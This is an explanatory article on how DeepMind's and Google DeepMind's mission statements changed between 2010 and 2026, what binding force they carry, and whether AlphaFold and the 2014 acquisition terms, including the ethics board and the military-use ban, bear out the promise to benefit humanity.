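# DeepMind's and Google DeepMind's mission statements on benefiting humanity

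## What have DeepMind and Google DeepMind said they are for?

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence laboratory that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, its own AI research team, in April 2023 to form Google DeepMind. The merged unit builds Gemini, the family of AI models behind Google's chatbot and the AI answers in its search engine. It also does scientific work, most famously on AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

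DeepMind's leaders have always described its purpose as broader than any product. Its current mission statement is "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". A statement like this describes an organisation's purpose to the public but doesn't by itself create a legal duty. Over the years, the founders and Google added firmer promises about ethics oversight, military work, patient data and the lab's legal form. How far those promises could be relied on depended a good deal on who owned the lab.

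### The lab and its owners

DeepMind's ambition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do the full range of cognitive tasks that people can do, is older than its slogans. In *DeepMind and Google*, the journalist Hodson describes Hassabis, then 34, walking on stage near San Francisco in August 2010 to talk about approaches to building AGI, and stalling before he said the term. Hassabis later reminded his staff that many people at the time thought AGI was science fiction and decades away.

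Legg became chief scientist. Suleyman set up many of the practical projects, including ones to save energy in Google's data centres and build tools for hospitals. He left for a job at Google in December 2019.

Google confirmed its purchase of DeepMind on 26 January 2014. Press reports put the price between $400 million and $650 million. The next year Google reorganised itself under Alphabet, a new listed holding company. DeepMind was then one of Alphabet's "other bets", the businesses it keeps separate from Google. Silicon UK's *Alphabet To Merge AI Units Deepmind And Google Brain* suggested that the 2023 merger might mean the lab was no longer an independent unit.

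Alphabet owns DeepMind Technologies Limited, a British company, through Google and at least one other company. CompTrack's *DeepMind Technologies Limited*, a copy of UK company register data, lists DeepMind Holdings Limited as the company's controller and shows that Alphabet ceased to be a registered controller on 4 November 2019. Alphabet remained the ultimate owner after that change.

DeepMind Technologies Limited and Google DeepMind are easy to confuse. DeepMind Technologies Limited is a British company with directors, shareholders and annual accounts, and it continued to exist after the merger. Google DeepMind is a unit of Google with staff in London and California, and it has no shareholders or constitution of its own. A mission statement from Google DeepMind therefore comes from part of a larger business.

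Hassabis ran the lab, and then the merged unit, until August 2026. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, he and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, told staff that Hassabis would become the unit's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had worked at the lab for 13 years, took over as senior vice president, reporting to Pichai. Nolan (2026) noted in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Kavukcuoglu did not inherit the title of chief executive.

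### The wording, in order

The best-known version of DeepMind's mission statement dates from its first years under Google. According to IBTimes UK, Hassabis said at a Google event in 2015 that the lab's primary mission was to "solve intelligence and use it to solve everything else". It would do this with general-purpose learning machines, programs that learn a task without anyone writing its rules into the software. He compared the project to the Apollo programme and said more than 100 research scientists were working on it.

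In the same talk, Hassabis explained why DeepMind had sold itself to a search company. He said the two companies' missions matched. Google's is to organise the world's information and make it universally accessible and useful, which Hassabis rephrased as empowering people through knowledge. He then described AGI as a process that turns unstructured information into knowledge people can act on. The missions fit well as he described them, but he had reworded both, and the match is loose enough that many other companies could have claimed one.

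A softer version, "Solve intelligence. Use it to make the world a better place", also circulated after the sale. It appears in an undated recruitment profile on the jobs site Escape the City.

By the end of the decade the language was more scholarly. Hassabis (2019) wrote in *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation* on 5 December that the mission was, and had been since the lab began, to "unlock answers to the world's biggest questions by understanding and recreating intelligence itself". In July 2021, DeepMind and EMBL-EBI, a European biology institute, released AlphaFold's predictions for human proteins. EMBL-EBI's *DeepMind and EMBL release the most complete database of predicted 3D structures* (2021) quotes Hassabis as saying that the goal had "always been" to build AI and then use it to speed up scientific discovery. The versions are roughly compatible, but both times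 Hassabis presented new wording as the original purpose, so none of these statements is good evidence of what the founders said in 2010.

DeepMind then added benefiting humanity to its stated mission. On 14 September 2022, *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) gave the lab's mission as "solve intelligence to advance science and benefit humanity". The wording may be a year or so older, because it also appears in an undated speaker biography of Hassabis, written no earlier than 2021, in *Using AI to accelerate scientific discovery* from CBMM, a brain and AI research centre at MIT. DeepMind had mentioned public benefit earlier, in its sponsor profile for the language-technology conference ACL 2020, which said it used its technologies "for widespread public benefit and scientific discovery".

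The company's annual accounts help date the last change. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2022 gives the company's mission as solving intelligence to advance science and benefit humanity. The accounts for 2023 and 2024 instead give it as "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity and improve billions of people's lives".

The company also rewrote the description of its business that comes directly before the mission in its strategic report. In 2022 it described itself as specialising in machine learning research and its application, "including" research services to other companies in the group. From 2023 it described itself as specialising in developing AI systems "through" such services. The later wording describes a company whose work consists of supplying its owner's other businesses, though the change of preposition may not mean much.

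The merger came between those two sets of accounts. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) gave staff most of the elements of a new mission, though he did not present them as one. He wrote of research and products that would "dramatically improve the lives of billions of people", and of building AI "in a bold and responsible way". Pichai's message of the same day, in *Google DeepMind* (Pichai and Hassabis), started from Google's own mission. He called AI the most significant way to deliver on that mission and said that the new unit's research would help to power Google's next products and services.

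The wording has held since then. In September 2025 Google DeepMind's website included the full sentence, "Our mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", and further down the same page the lab still described itself as committed to "solving intelligence", now in quotation marks. At the end of November 2026 the headline on its *Careers* page was "Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". That page still listed Hassabis as chief executive nearly four months after he gave up the post, so the headline shows little more than that nobody had withdrawn the slogan. The lab's partners also repeat it. AlphaFold Protein Structure Database's *What are proteins?* introduces Google DeepMind as a scientific discovery company committed to building AI responsibly to benefit humanity.

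### What changed from one version to the next

The table breaks down the four main versions of the mission statement. The last column is an interpretation, because the lab has never said what would count as failure.

| Version | What the lab is to do | By what means | For whom | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Solve intelligence, then everything else | General-purpose learning machines | Nobody in particular | No general intelligence, or big problems that survive it |
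| 2019 | Answer the world's biggest questions | Understanding and recreating intelligence | Nobody in particular | The questions stay open |
| 2022 | Solve intelligence | Unstated | Science and humanity | No general intelligence, or one that helps neither |
| Since 2023 | Build AI | "Responsibly" | Humanity; in the accounts, also "billions of people" | Careless building, or more harm than good |

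"Solve everything else" is an absurd promise, and dropping it may seem more modest, but the new wording also made it harder to tell whether the lab had succeeded. The Apollo comparison worked because a moon landing either happens or does not. "Solve intelligence" is much vaguer, but it describes something the lab had not achieved and might never achieve. The lab was already building AI when it adopted the phrase "build AI", so every new model counts as progress, and no result would show that the work was finished or had failed.

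The old mission also put intelligence first and its uses second, though DeepMind never followed that order strictly. In 2015 Hassabis was already talking about better YouTube recommendations, and in his 2019 post he mentioned helping people find apps in Google's Play Store. Still, someone at DeepMind who thought product work was a distraction could have cited the old mission in support, but could not cite the current one. On its careers page, the lab invites applicants to work on "landmark products", including Gemini, and describes itself as the engine room for AI innovation at Google. Hassabis used almost the same image, with evident pride, in his August 2026 note to staff.

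Adding "responsibly" made the mission stricter in one respect, because a lab that built AGI recklessly would have fulfilled the 2015 wording but not the present one.

How much the word adds in practice depends on who defines it, and Google writes the standard that its own staff apply. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, said in an interview with Google Cloud that the sentence is about how the lab brings its technology into the outside world, both at release and before it. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page, the work follows the AI Principles, Google's published rules for its AI work, and an internal Responsibility and Safety Council evaluates research, projects and collaborations. Ibrahim and another executive chair the council.

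The adverb "responsibly" is also weaker than some of DeepMind's earlier wording. In the 2020 conference profile, DeepMind said it was "ensuring safety and ethics are the highest priority". That ranks safety and ethics above other goals, so a reader could check whether a decision put them first. "Responsibly" doesn't give a ranking, and neither does "bold and responsible", which Hassabis and Pichai both used in April 2023. Their phrase leaves open what happens when boldness and responsibility conflict.

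"Humanity" did a different job. Until it arrived, the main versions had no beneficiary at all, and a lab that solved intelligence for one company's private use would have met the 2015 wording as well as any other. That gap is now closed, but only with a word that nobody at the lab has defined in any version of the mission. The neighbouring texts make matters worse, because they swap in other words as if these were the same:

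- On its About page Google DeepMind says it is working to ensure that AI "benefits everyone". Taken literally this is extremely demanding, since one person left worse off would break it.
- To "benefit humanity" could mean a gain on balance, with losers. It could also take in people not yet born.
- To "improve billions of people's lives" can leave billions of others out. For a company whose Gemini app had over 950 million monthly users in August 2026, it is also close to a sales target.

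A cheaper search engine, a cure for malaria and a safe transition to AGI would all benefit humanity in some sense. Work on one takes researchers and computers away from the others, and the mission statement doesn't help in choosing between them.

The lab has not said in any version of its mission statement who judges whether humanity has benefited. It came closest on its 2025 website, where it pledged to act "in service of society's needs and expectations", but it described no way for society to tell it what those were.

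None of this is unusual. Google has never defined "useful" in its own mission either, and a purpose vague enough for thousands of employees to share can still attract people who care about it and influence what they argue for at work. The vagueness becomes a problem when someone outside the company wants to rely on the mission statement. The wording then matters less than what kind of promise the statement is and who can withdraw it.

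### Four kinds of promise

All the statements quoted so far are slogans. The people who run the lab can change them without notice or anyone's consent, and did so several times in about ten years. Outsiders who dislike a change can complain, and employees can leave. The slogans' only force is that the lab suffers some embarrassment when its conduct departs from them too visibly.

A **company policy** is more specific, and staff can apply it to cases. DeepMind's Operating Principles are the best example from before the merger. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues listed ten in 2022: six commitments, such as social benefit and accountability to people, and four kinds of work the lab would refuse, including weapons and surveillance. A committee of lab staff met every two weeks to review projects.

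It seems to have influenced how the lab released AlphaFold. Before the release, the lab consulted more than 30 outside experts on biology, biosecurity, human rights and other fields. The team had considered leaving out AlphaFold's low-confidence predictions, but the experts persuaded them to publish these with clear labels, and the committee then endorsed the plan. This account comes from the lab itself. AlphaFold was also a fairly easy case compared with a project that the owner wants and the policy forbids, because the experts thought it would not make harm meaningfully easier and many of them argued for free access.

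A policy is weak on that test because whoever issued it can rewrite it. In the 2022 post, DeepMind said that it kept refining its principles and that they were consistent with Google's AI Principles. The current website directs readers to the AI Principles. DeepMind's managers could amend the lab's own list, but Google controls the AI Principles, which it issued in 2018 and rewrote in February 2025.

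A **contract term** is the first of these that the promising side cannot drop on its own. Both parties have to agree to a change, and either can go to court if the other breaks the term. The 2014 terms, which DeepMind's founders reportedly obtained when they sold to Google, would belong here if they were part of a binding agreement. But generally only the parties can enforce a contract, so members of the public could not sue over a clause meant to benefit humanity. And when a parent company makes a promise to a subsidiary it wholly owns, it can have the subsidiary release it from that promise. A promise to the founders personally would be harder to drop, as long as they were willing to enforce it.

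The last kind is a **purpose written into a company's constitution**, which sets out what the company may do and how it governs itself. For a British company, this means the articles of association. Directors must follow the articles, and a new chief executive cannot change them. The company's members can, normally with three-quarters of the votes. That majority is hard to get in a company with thousands of shareholders, but the sole owner of a subsidiary has all the votes and can easily change the articles unless the founders have added another safeguard, such as a veto for an outside body.

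In the United States, a founder can also set up a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with profit. Jeff Dean, who became Google's chief scientist at the time of the 2023 merger, did so in August 2026, when he left to start a research company called Discovery Loop, with Alphabet as a founding investor. According to Nolan, he told the New York Times that working outside a public company lets the team make decisions that may not be in its purest financial interest.

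## Why would solving intelligence benefit everyone, and has it?

In 2010 DeepMind's founders showed British investors a two-step business plan: solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. Hassabis described the pitch in a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published in June. He said the investors were confused, but the founders were serious. Solving intelligence meant building AGI, and "everything else" meant, for Hassabis, mainly the big questions in science and medicine. There were too many to tackle in one lifetime, so he decided to build a tool for the people working on them.

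For that plan to benefit humanity, four things have to be true:

1. People can build a general intelligence.
2. They can turn it on any problem.
3. A lack of intelligence is what holds science back.
4. The solutions reach people at large.

The last claim is the weakest, because whether a cure reaches the people who need it depends on who owns it and on what terms they release it, and more capable AI doesn't change either. AlphaFold is the best available test of the argument because it is a scientific success whose successive versions were released on very different terms.

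### From general intelligence to any problem

In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), an interview by a senior Google executive, Hassabis calls the human brain the only proof so far that general intelligence can exist. He thinks of the brain as an approximate Turing machine, the idealised computer Alan Turing described, which can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. If he is right, AGI is possible in principle, because another machine could learn whatever a brain can.

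The brain argument gives no date for AGI. At Stanford, Hassabis guessed 2030, give or take a year. His demanding test for AGI is whether a system that knew only what physicists knew in 1910 could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. *DeepMind delusion* (2026), The Critic's hostile review of a book about Hassabis, objects that few serious practitioners expect AGI soon. But the founders' argument doesn't depend on AGI arriving soon, because it could still benefit everyone if it arrived in 2050.

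Current AI methods don't suit every problem. Hassabis looks for three features before using them: an enormous number of possible answers, enough data (or a good enough simulator) to learn which answers are plausible, and a clear objective to maximise or minimise. He says many problems qualify, such as fusion, weather and the design of materials. AGI would presumably depend less on these features.

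But much of "everything else" has no agreed objective. Disputes over how much a rich country should pay to cut emissions, or who should get a scarce drug first, are partly about what to aim for. A very intelligent system could set out the options and their likely consequences, and people would still disagree about which to choose.

### AlphaFold as the test case

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Protein structure prediction means working out that shape from the order of the amino acids alone, without an experiment.

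Solving one protein structure by experiment costs $100,000 or more and takes months to years, according to Hill and Stein (2026) in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*. Predicting structures also suited DeepMind's methods almost perfectly. An average protein could fold in roughly 10^300 ways, far too many to check, but biologists had spent decades collecting about 150,000 known structures, from which a program could learn the patterns. The objective came from physics, because proteins tend to settle into low-energy shapes.

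In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 out of 100, and a score of about 90 counts as comparable to experimental results. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

DeepMind released AlphaFold's code in July 2021 and, with EMBL-EBI, put the first few hundred thousand predicted protein structures online. A year later, the partners expanded the database to more than 200 million structures, covering nearly every known protein. They left out viral proteins for safety reasons. Anyone, including drug companies, can download the rest for free.

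The database is very widely used, though the figures need some care. *AlphaFold*, a fifth-anniversary post by Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025), reported that over 3 million researchers in more than 190 countries had used it, including over a million in low- and middle-income countries. At Stanford, Hassabis said that three million researchers use AlphaFold "pretty much every day", a much stronger claim than the post supports. *AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025) gave a narrower count based on papers that cite AlphaFold 2. It estimated that 63,000 researchers had built on AlphaFold 2's methods in papers citing it directly, and over 726,000 in work further along the chain of citations.

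Even the lowest of these numbers is remarkable for a tool released in 2021. AlphaFold is meant to predict the shapes of proteins that biologists already know about, so the complaint in The Critic's review that it has discovered no proteins is beside the point.

AlphaFold is strong evidence that AI can help science, but it doesn't show that anyone had to solve intelligence first. Hassabis describes it as a specialised system that borrows ideas from general ones. Its benefit arrived without AGI, which counts slightly against the original order of the plan.

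### Was intelligence the bottleneck?

The most careful evidence on what scientists did with AlphaFold's predictions comes from the economists Hill and Stein. Of roughly 570,000 proteins in a curated database, only about 8% had an experimental structure before the release. AlphaFold revealed little about the shapes of these proteins because biologists already knew them, so Hill and Stein compared research on this group with research on the rest from 2017 to 2024.

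The numbers of papers on the two groups of proteins followed similar trends until AlphaFold arrived. Afterwards, papers on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25% relative to the others, and by 35 to 40% in 2024 alone. Those papers were also more likely to cite AlphaFold, so it is the likely cause of the increase. Because the increase is relative, part of it may come from biologists shifting their attention away from proteins they already understood well. Still, many biologists now study proteins they would probably have left alone without AlphaFold.

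Hill and Stein then looked for an effect on early drug discovery by counting published laboratory tests of whether candidate molecules act on a given protein. In the three years after the release, they found no significant increase in tests on proteins with newly predicted structures. The estimates are imprecise, and drug companies keep many such tests private. Hill and Stein suggest that biologists need to do more basic research on these proteins before anyone can use them as drug targets. If so, the missing structures were one of several obstacles to developing new drugs.

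Experimenters also still solve almost the same number of protein structures each year, but they work differently. One common X-ray method is faster when they start from a rough model. By the end of the study, when experimenters reported their starting model for a protein unlike any already solved, it was an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time.

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson reported that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted experimental structures at a rate 45 to 49% higher than the baseline for structural biology. Google DeepMind supported the study, though the Innovation Growth Lab, which published it, says it kept full control of the methods and the report.

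AlphaFold users produced much more than their colleagues while the field's total barely changed, most likely because biologists who were already productive adopted the tool sooner. They would then look more productive than their colleagues even if AlphaFold had no effect on their output. Hill and Stein cite separate research that found this pattern of adoption, and Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge that they can't rule it out. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found a much smaller difference in published papers, with users publishing 2.5% more per researcher.

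Google DeepMind has been less cautious with the same evidence. In the anniversary post, Hassabis and colleagues repeated the finding that papers linked to AlphaFold 2 are twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles, but left out that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 saw no such increase across their work as a whole. They also wrote that over 30% of AlphaFold-related research focuses on understanding disease. Using standard medical subject labels, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson put the share at 9.4% of papers citing AlphaFold directly and 14.8% of those further along the citation chain, compared with about 24% for structural biology in general. Hassabis and colleagues didn't explain how they counted, so a different definition may account for the gap. On either count, AlphaFold has so far done more for biology than for medicine.

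### Who gets the later versions?

Hassabis gives two main reasons for giving AlphaFold 2 away. DeepMind alone could have explored only a small part of what the structures made possible, and because it had trained the system on public data, it seemed right to give something back to the biologists who had produced that data. He thinks the predictions would have been hugely valuable as private property. He says Google's executives agreed easily to the release, and he doubts that every company would have. That is to their credit, but it also means the free release depended on the owner's goodwill.

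In 2021, the year of the free release, Alphabet founded Isomorphic Labs to develop drugs with the technology, and Hassabis became its chief executive. This gave Alphabet a business that could profit from predicting molecules better than its competitors.

Google DeepMind and Isomorphic developed AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA and the small molecules that make up most drugs. This makes it far more useful to drug companies than its predecessor. *Nature* published the paper in May 2024 without the code. Researchers could use the system through a website, for non-commercial work only, with a daily limit on predictions and a short list of permitted small molecules. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest because, without the code, other researchers could not properly check or build on the result.

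Pushmeet Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's science work, told *Nature* at the time that the lab was balancing scientists' access against Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery. In November 2024 the lab released the code for non-commercial use and offered the trained model to academics on request.

In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs described a drug design engine of its own that makes more accurate predictions than AlphaFold 3 (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). In a funding announcement that November, the company called the engine proprietary (Isomorphic Labs, 2026).

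| System | Made public | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 2021 | Anyone, for any purpose (the trained model since 2022) |
| AlphaFold 3 | 2024 | Researchers doing non-commercial work, at first only through a website |
| Isomorphic's drug design engine | Described in 2026, not released | Isomorphic, for its own drugs and those it develops with partners |

So the terms became tighter as the systems became more useful for making drugs. Competitors have partly offset this, though Alphabet can't take credit for sharing those benefits. Within months of the AlphaFold 3 paper, outside groups were building similar systems, and one from MIT, Boltz-1, is free even for commercial use.

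There is a decent case for developing drugs commercially. Clinical trials are very expensive, and investors fund them because a successful drug makes money. A patient whose cancer treatment came from Isomorphic would benefit whether or not Alphabet's shareholders did, and patents eventually expire. But commercial drugs benefit the public more slowly than a free database does, and the first people to gain are usually those who can pay, or whose governments and insurers can.

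Isomorphic hasn't yet tested a drug in people. Hassabis originally said its AI-designed drugs would be in clinical trials by the end of 2025. In January, he moved the date to the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026). By May, he was saying that he "misspoke" and had meant preclinical work, the testing done before human trials (Quartz, 2026).

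The company's president, Max Jaderberg, said in early November that its drugs were still at that stage (Dina, 2026, *Isomorphic Labs valuation could hit $50bn in a $5bn funding round*). Two weeks later the company raised $5 billion from Alphabet and outside investors. Hassabis wouldn't give a new target for trials (Dina, 2026, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in a round led by Sequoia and Greenoaks*). He said Isomorphic had more than 20 programmes under way and would have more to announce in 2027.

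Five years without a clinical trial is not unusual for a new drug company, and the missed dates are better evidence that Hassabis's forecasts were too optimistic than that the science is failing. Other companies have moved faster. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Insilico, a competitor, already had drug candidates in trials in China. No regulator had approved an AI-designed drug by mid-November 2026, so the medical benefit that Hassabis most often promises is still a forecast.

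### Hassabis's own verdict

When asked at Stanford how the 2010 plan was going, Hassabis said its "broad arcs" had gone "unbelievably well" and the technology had done as well as he had imagined 20 years earlier, or better. He also suggested that the lab might go back to the original mission statement.

AGI research has not happened in the setting he planned. He had wanted to build AGI in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, where leading researchers would criticise each other's ideas and take time to understand each step. AGI might then have arrived ten years later. In the meantime, the researchers would have developed specialised systems like AlphaFold from this work and used them to cure diseases.

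Chatbots upset this plan. Hassabis said the big scientific surprise of the past 15 years was how much a model could learn from language alone. That made AI a commercial product that companies could improve with engineering and money, and it set off what he called perhaps the most ferocious competition there has ever been. A lab now loses ground if it takes longer than its rivals to make a system safe. He wants governments to help change this with regulation that can adapt quickly.

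Hassabis's account is candid, but he talks about the race partly as if it were outside his control, even though Google DeepMind is one of the main competitors and releases products into the same market. His preferred plan also differs from the slogan he says he might bring back, because it would have delivered many of the benefits before AGI.

Hassabis was less positive about the benefits so far than his lab's publicity. He called AlphaFold an unequivocal good but said there weren't enough examples like it. He said there should be 20 AlphaFolds, and that the industry should stop talking about curing cancer and actually cure it.

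He also said that the gains from AGI must reach everyone, not just a few people, companies or countries. He thinks a world of abundance would need a new kind of economic system, since the existing ones are all based on scarcity. He didn't say what the new system would be, but he urged economists to start planning for it and said that answers and concrete actions were needed now.

His most specific idea is that if AI cuts the cost of developing a drug from billions of dollars to tens of millions or less, Isomorphic could earn money from drugs for diseases that affect richer countries and find cures for other diseases without needing a return. In the interview with Manyika, he put improving health first among the benefits he hopes for, especially for diseases that hit poorer places hardest.

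This has some precedent. DeepMind worked with the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, a nonprofit, to help researchers start from predicted structures instead of spending years finding them. But the plan for Isomorphic depends on costs falling enormously, and a better design engine doesn't by itself make human trials cheap. It also depends on the company's owners agreeing to spend money they could keep. Hassabis called the plan his dream but didn't specify a share of revenue or a date. Isomorphic's November announcement lists how it will use the $5 billion but doesn't mention philanthropic work.

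The Critic's reviewer thinks the investment boom is driven partly by a much bleaker expectation, that AI will destroy the value of other industries and a handful of technology companies will capture it. That may be too pessimistic, because customers often keep much of the gain when something gets cheaper. But in his remarks, Hassabis describes no mechanism that would prevent this outcome.

### Deciding what benefits people who disagree

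Even an owner determined to benefit everyone would have to decide what counts as a benefit. Some of the lab's own researchers treat this as an open question. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished several things an AI system might follow, including a person's instructions, intentions, preferences and interests. These can conflict, as when someone asks for something that is bad for them. A request may also benefit the person making it but harm their neighbours.

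Gabriel argued that researchers shouldn't try to find the one true morality and build it into machines. People disagree too deeply about morality, and whoever chose would be imposing their view on everyone else. The task is instead to find principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair. He discussed three ways to look for them:

- People could look for principles that different moral traditions already share, such as basic human rights.
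- They could choose principles without knowing what position they would hold in society, a thought experiment called the veil of ignorance.
- They could combine their views by voting or some other democratic method.

Other researchers at the lab based an experiment on the last of these. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues tested a system called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. People in small groups in the UK each wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them, so the system could pick one with broad support. The members then criticised that statement, and the system revised it.

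The studies involved 5,734 people. In the main comparison, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, and found them clearer and less biased. Group members' views also tended to move closer together afterward. A virtual citizens' assembly, with members chosen to represent the UK population, gave similar results.

The margin of 56 to 44 is modest, and the human mediators were not professionals. More importantly, agreeing on a statement, such as "benefit humanity", is much easier than agreeing on a decision. Tessler and colleagues found, however, that successful statements made room for minority criticisms, which is some protection against empty compromise.

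Later work has moved further from the idea of a single answer. *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), by Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, argues that an AI system's principles should come from a fair process that the company could justify to everyone the system affects. It isn't enough, they argue, for the system to follow its user's intentions or to be helpful, honest and harmless. Also in 2025, Joel Leibo and colleagues questioned whether people would converge on shared values even after long discussion. They compared society to a patchwork quilt and proposed that AI systems adapt to the norms of different communities.

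This research is serious, and it uses the word "humanity" more literally than the mission statement does. But Google has not publicly committed to letting any of it govern the company's decisions. The groups that used the Habermas Machine discussed British politics and had no vote on which products Google should release or who should get AlphaFold 3. A fair process of the kind Gabriel and Keeling describe would bind the company only if Alphabet agreed to accept results it disliked.

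## What did Google agree to when it bought DeepMind in 2014?

DeepMind's founders tried to get a commitment of that kind from Google before they sold it the company. Google reportedly agreed to several conditions. The best known are an ethics board and a ban on military use. Neither side has published the contract, so the 2014 terms are publicly known only from a leak, a few remarks by the founders and reporters' anonymous sources. These accounts disagree about what the ethics board was for.

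### Why the founders sold

Hassabis had always told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent, which he thought was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. He changed his mind when the big technology companies began competing for AI researchers, according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history that draws on interviews with more than 80 people.

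DeepMind had to compete for researchers with far richer companies such as Google. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two of his graduate students offered themselves to the highest bidder. DeepMind joined the bidding but soon dropped out, and the three went to Google for $44 million. Two years earlier, the investor Peter Thiel and his fund had invested about $2.25 million in DeepMind.

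Accounts differ on how badly DeepMind needed money. Hodson wrote that it had plenty of cash, and that Hassabis had sketched a plan to pay for research by designing games. A LessWrong forum review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, describes funding constraints that grew until the founders gave in. By late 2012 Thiel had decided against investing more, and Hassabis resented the time he spent raising money. Both accounts could be right, because a company can have enough money to pay its staff for another year but far too little to build AGI. The reviewer thinks Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power.

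The reviewer also points out that OpenAI and Anthropic later showed an independent lab could raise the money, though with difficulty. But they raised most of it years after the sale, when investors took AI far more seriously.

Facebook also wanted to buy DeepMind, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered the founders a bigger payout, which Hassabis has since discussed in an interview with Fortune. According to Metz and colleagues, Zuckerberg wouldn't agree to the founders' conditions. The *Book review* gives a different reason, that Hassabis turned Zuckerberg down because Zuckerberg didn't see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. The founders' decision to take less money is fairly good evidence that they meant their conditions if those conditions were the reason for it, but weaker evidence if the reason was Zuckerberg's lack of interest in AI.

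Elon Musk, who had already invested in DeepMind, also tried to buy it, supposedly to safeguard it for humanity. The founders rejected his bid. It isn't clear whether he or Google offered them more autonomy, but without Thiel's support he might have struggled to raise enough money.

Even the price is uncertain. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* gave it as $400 million, and Mizroch (2015) gave roughly the same figure in a Wall Street Journal report, *Google on Artificial-Intelligence Panic*. Hurn (2017), in the Guardian article *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*, put it at £400 million, about $660 million at the time. Hodson gives $600 million. Metz and colleagues and the Berggruen Institute's profile *Mustafa Suleyman* give $650 million. The higher figures seem more likely, and a confusion between pounds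 and dollars may explain the lowest one.

The founders saw the sale as a trade of ownership for resources. According to Hodson, Hassabis expected DeepMind to run as a separate entity, backed by Google's cash and computers, without losing control. Google did provide the resources. In 2017 DeepMind spent £200 million on staff alone and lost £282 million, and Google's parent company covered the loss. According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, that money let scientists pursue speculative research without worrying much about revenue.

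Owners normally give up control of a company when they sell all its shares, so the DeepMind founders' hopes of keeping control depended on the conditions they had attached to the sale.

### The evidence for each term

Some of the reported terms are much better supported than others:

- **An ethics board.** The Information, a technology news site, reported this from a leak in January 2014. Google didn't confirm it when it announced the purchase, but senior people at DeepMind later did, as Hurn noted. No other term has better support.
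- **No military use.** Mizroch reported this in 2015, and Metz and colleagues list it as one of two conditions that the founders insisted on. In an interview for TIME, Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, put it to Hassabis that he had signed a contract with this term and that Google now sold DeepMind's technology to militaries. Hassabis denied that he had compromised, but he didn't dispute that the contract existed. He would probably have corrected the question if it had been wrong.
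- **No use for surveillance.** This rests on Mizroch, who wrote that the ban also covered "intelligence purposes". That would include spying by governments, but perhaps not surveillance by the police or by a private company. Metz and colleagues mention only military use.
- **A London base.** Hodson wrote that Hassabis had always insisted on staying in London. He may have had this written into the contract or simply had an understanding with Google.
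- **Research freedom.** The evidence is again Hodson's description of a separate entity. DeepMind did keep its own research agenda for years, but Google might have allowed that without any clause requiring it.
- **Control over AGI.** Hodson reported a separate agreement on this, on the word of one anonymous source.

### The ethics board

The leak left people guessing what the board was supposed to prevent. Lin and Selinger (2014), in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, pointed out that Google had bought seven robotics companies in December 2013 alone, including Boston Dynamics, which had contracts with the US military. The purchase of DeepMind might have been connected with those companies, or Google might just have wanted a better search engine. Lin and Selinger asked what had worried DeepMind enough to insist on a board.

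At an event in London in June 2015, almost a year and a half after the sale, Suleyman wouldn't say who sat on the ethics board, how Google chose them or what powers they would have, according to Mizroch. He said Google would make it public "in due course". When someone asked why it was secret, he said he completely agreed with the criticism and had said the same to Larry Page, Google's co-founder. He added, "Fundamentally we remain a corporation". Suleyman had been the keenest of DeepMind's leaders on having an ethics board, according to the *Book review*, but he apparently couldn't publish its membership without Google's agreement.

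The board probably hadn't met when he spoke. Metz and colleagues, citing three people familiar with the meeting, report that the board first met on 14 August 2015 in a conference room next to Musk's office at SpaceX. Musk and Page had fallen out about a month earlier at Musk's birthday party. Page looked forward to a future in which many kinds of intelligence competed and the best won. Musk said this would be the end of humanity, and Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life.

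The two men now had to discuss the safety of a lab that one had tried to buy and the other owned. Metz and colleagues report no agreement from the meeting. By the end of the year, Musk had helped found OpenAI, a competing lab. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, was also invited to the SpaceX meeting and later sat on OpenAI's board.

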